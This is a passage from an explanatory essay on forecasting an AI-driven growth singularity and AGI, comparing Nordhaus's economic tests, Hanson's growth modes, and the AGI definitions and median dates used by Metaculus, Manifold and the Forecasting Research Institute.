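Investment has changed more. According to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), capital spending by five large technology companies equalled 2.3 per cent of US output in the first nine months of 2026, up from 1.33 per cent in 2025, though some of that spending was abroad. This spending could raise information capital's share of all capital, which would make the fifth test look more positive even if the new machines produced little of value.

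In an online forum's discussion of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter objects that Nordhaus combines fairly little short-term data with an opinionated model. The data also come from machines that could not do most human work. This matters because, as Nordhaus explains, cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, but cutting it from one to none makes the ratio infinite. He says that steam and electricity multiplied human work, whereas a singularity would replace the intelligence behind it. Past estimates of σ are a weak guide to machines that could replace that intelligence. The tests are therefore good evidence that no gradual takeover was far advanced, but poor evidence against a sudden takeover.

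### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He found three modes of growth: hunting, farming and industry. Each multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before. He concluded that this pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with output doubling in days instead of years. If output now doubles every fifteen years, a hundredfold speed-up would make it double every 55 days.

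Three modes provide only two transitions from which to predict the next. If the two speed-ups had been 50-fold and 200-fold, the typical figure would still be 100. Assuming the logarithms of such speed-ups follow a normal curve, an 80 per cent prediction interval for the next one would then run from about 2.5 to 4,000. At the ends of that range, output would double every six years or every day and a half. The calculation also assumes that another transition will occur and resemble the earlier ones, which two cases cannot establish.

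The timing is less sensitive. If industry multiplies output by 500 rather than 200 before the next mode begins, that mode starts 1.3 doublings, or about 20 years, later. But the range of 200 to 500 also comes from only two completed modes.

The data are another source of doubt. Hanson adapted a series by the economist Brad DeLong, who used population estimates to extend modern output figures into the distant past. A simple sum of four exponential curves fits the adapted series as well as Hanson's three modes do when combined by a formula that lets one mode replace or complement another, so even the number of modes depends on the formula.

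Some economists doubt that growth is exponential within each period. Philippon (2023) argues in *Additive Growth* that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find in *Is Growth Additive?* that professional forecasts fit the same pattern. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 every year, its growth rate falls from 2 per cent to 1 per cent in fifty years. So part of the slowdown that Nordhaus found could come from measuring growth in percentages.

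Knowing what caused past accelerations would be more useful than counting them. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains that for most of the last 10,000 years, higher output led to more people, capital and technology, which raised output again. The loop weakened when people stopped having more children as they got richer, and output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years. AI that could do people's work might restore the loop, because an economy can build more machines as it gets richer. Whether AI could raise growth to 30 per cent a year, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, depends largely on how well it can replace labour, which is also Nordhaus's question about σ.

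### Three definitions of general AI

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can do most of what people can, need a definition precise enough to determine whether they came true. The forecasting website Metaculus has two well-known questions. One, Metaculus (2023), defines "weakly general AI" by tasks that a typical college-educated person can easily complete. The other sets more demanding criteria for the "first general AI system", and Manifold's prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* copies them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a third definition, based on jobs.

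| Event | What the AI must do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Pass a set of tests as one unified system, including a Turing test and the video game Montezuma's Revenge | 23 August 2028 |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | Pass harder tests as one unified system, including a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and a robotics requirement | October 2032 |
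| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |

The Metaculus dates come from its list of AGI questions on 26 July 2026, when about 1,800 people had forecast the first event and 1,900 the second. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, asking when more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. That agreement could come some time after an AI first meets the definition.

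The institute's dates also leave out the chance that AGI does not arrive this century. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that the panel would agree before 2100. If it did, the chance that it would do so by 2039 was 25 per cent, rising to 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. A person with exactly these views would put the overall chance by 2050 at 40 per cent, and would not reach 50 per cent until the late 2050s.

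### How much the definitions explain

Comparing forecasts that differ in only one respect gives some idea of how much the definitions matter. The institute also asked when an AI would succeed at least 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more.

| What differs | What stays the same | Gap between medians |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI or first general AI system | Metaculus, July 2026 | 4 years |
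| Eight-hour software tasks (2030) or AGI (2050) | The institute's experts | 20 years |
| Eight-hour software tasks (2028) or AGI (2047) | The institute's superforecasters | 19 years |
| Experts or superforecasters | The institute's AGI question | 3 years |
| Experts or the general public | The question on eight-hour tasks | 7 years |
| Metaculus's first general AI system or the institute's AGI | Neither the people nor the question | 18 years |

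Changing the event being forecast can move the same experts' median by 20 years, so different definitions could account for the whole 18-year gap between Metaculus and the institute. But the forecasters, the way each question is settled and the condition about 2100 also differ, and these may explain some or all of the gap.

Forecasters can disagree just as much when they use the same definition. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* cites a 2022 survey in which 33 superforecasters, using Metaculus's definition, gave a median chance of only 25 per cent that AGI would arrive by 2048. Many people have shortened their forecasts since then, which explains some of the difference from Metaculus's forecast. 80,000 Hours also suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI.

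An AI that could do every office job but could not control a robot would meet the institute's definition but not the criteria of Metaculus's second question. The institute's definition is therefore not simply a harder version of the Metaculus one, and either event could come first.

Definitions also cannot explain why forecasts change over time. In August 2025, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was 19 April 2027. By July 2026 the median was sixteen months later, although AI had improved rapidly in between. One possible reason is that the remaining obstacles are specific to the question. A bettor on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of Montezuma's Revenge, an old video game, and the requirement for a unified system. Developers have little commercial reason to make their best model play the game. In March 2026, Longterm Wiki recorded the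 median for the first general AI system as September 2032, and it had hardly moved by July.

### Which events would imply an intelligence explosion?

Weakly general AI would not imply a singularity, because a system could pass every test and still be useless at designing AI. 80,000 Hours similarly criticizes the harder Metaculus question for not requiring a system to complete long projects or produce new scientific insights.

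The institute's AGI comes closest to Good's ultraintelligent machine, because AI research is a mainly non-physical occupation. But progress could still be slow after an AI met the definition. If people had to do the remaining tenth of a researcher's tasks, and those tasks took a tenth of the researcher's time, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to tenfold. An AI could also meet the definition while costing five times as much as a person, so a laboratory with a fixed budget would get less research by replacing its staff.

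The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, which is more directly relevant because it concerns work inside an AI company, but its arrival would not show how much research had sped up. Economic growth above 20 per cent a year would be strong evidence of a transformed economy, though Nordhaus's model reaches that rate with steady innovation.

None of these dates determines what happens afterwards, which Metaculus covers in a separate question. In early 2025, its forecasters expected 42 months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI, an event that also needs a definition.

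### What a forecast that can be scored leaves out

Economic statistics take time to register a change. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) says they can also miss benefits that ordinary prices do not capture. If a free chatbot replaces a paid tutor and teaches just as well, measured output falls even though the student learns as much. Nordhaus's tests could therefore miss some progress whose benefits are unpaid. They could also be late to detect major advances made in a laboratory, because other firms may need to reorganise their work before they can use them.

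Defined events can be observed sooner than changes in economic growth, but a system can more easily meet their criteria in a narrow way. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the possibility that a system unable to develop new capabilities for itself might qualify as the first general AI system. People can also dispute whether an event has occurred. For weakly general AI, Metaculus accepts a confident, credible statement from the developers and settles disputes by a vote of the question's author and two AI experts.

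Dated events are useful to forecast because people can find out who was right. If one forecaster gives an event a 70 per cent chance by 2028 and another gives it 20 per cent, their squared errors are 0.09 and 0.64 if it happens by then, and 0.49 and 0.04 if it doesn't. Because one result could be luck, it takes a series of results to show whose forecasts deserve more trust.

In the 2026 survey of the institute's panel, the median expert expected AI to reach a time horizon of 3.4 hours at an 80 per cent success rate by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. An earlier survey, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, found that AI benchmark results had outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. These results are a reason to suspect that the panel's near-term forecasts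 are too cautious, though they are weaker evidence about its forecasts for 2050.

Kurzweil's prediction that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 can be scored in the same way once people agree on the rules of the test. His prediction that intelligence will expand a millionfold cannot be scored, because he does not say what to measure in 2045 to tell a millionfold gain from a thousandfold one.
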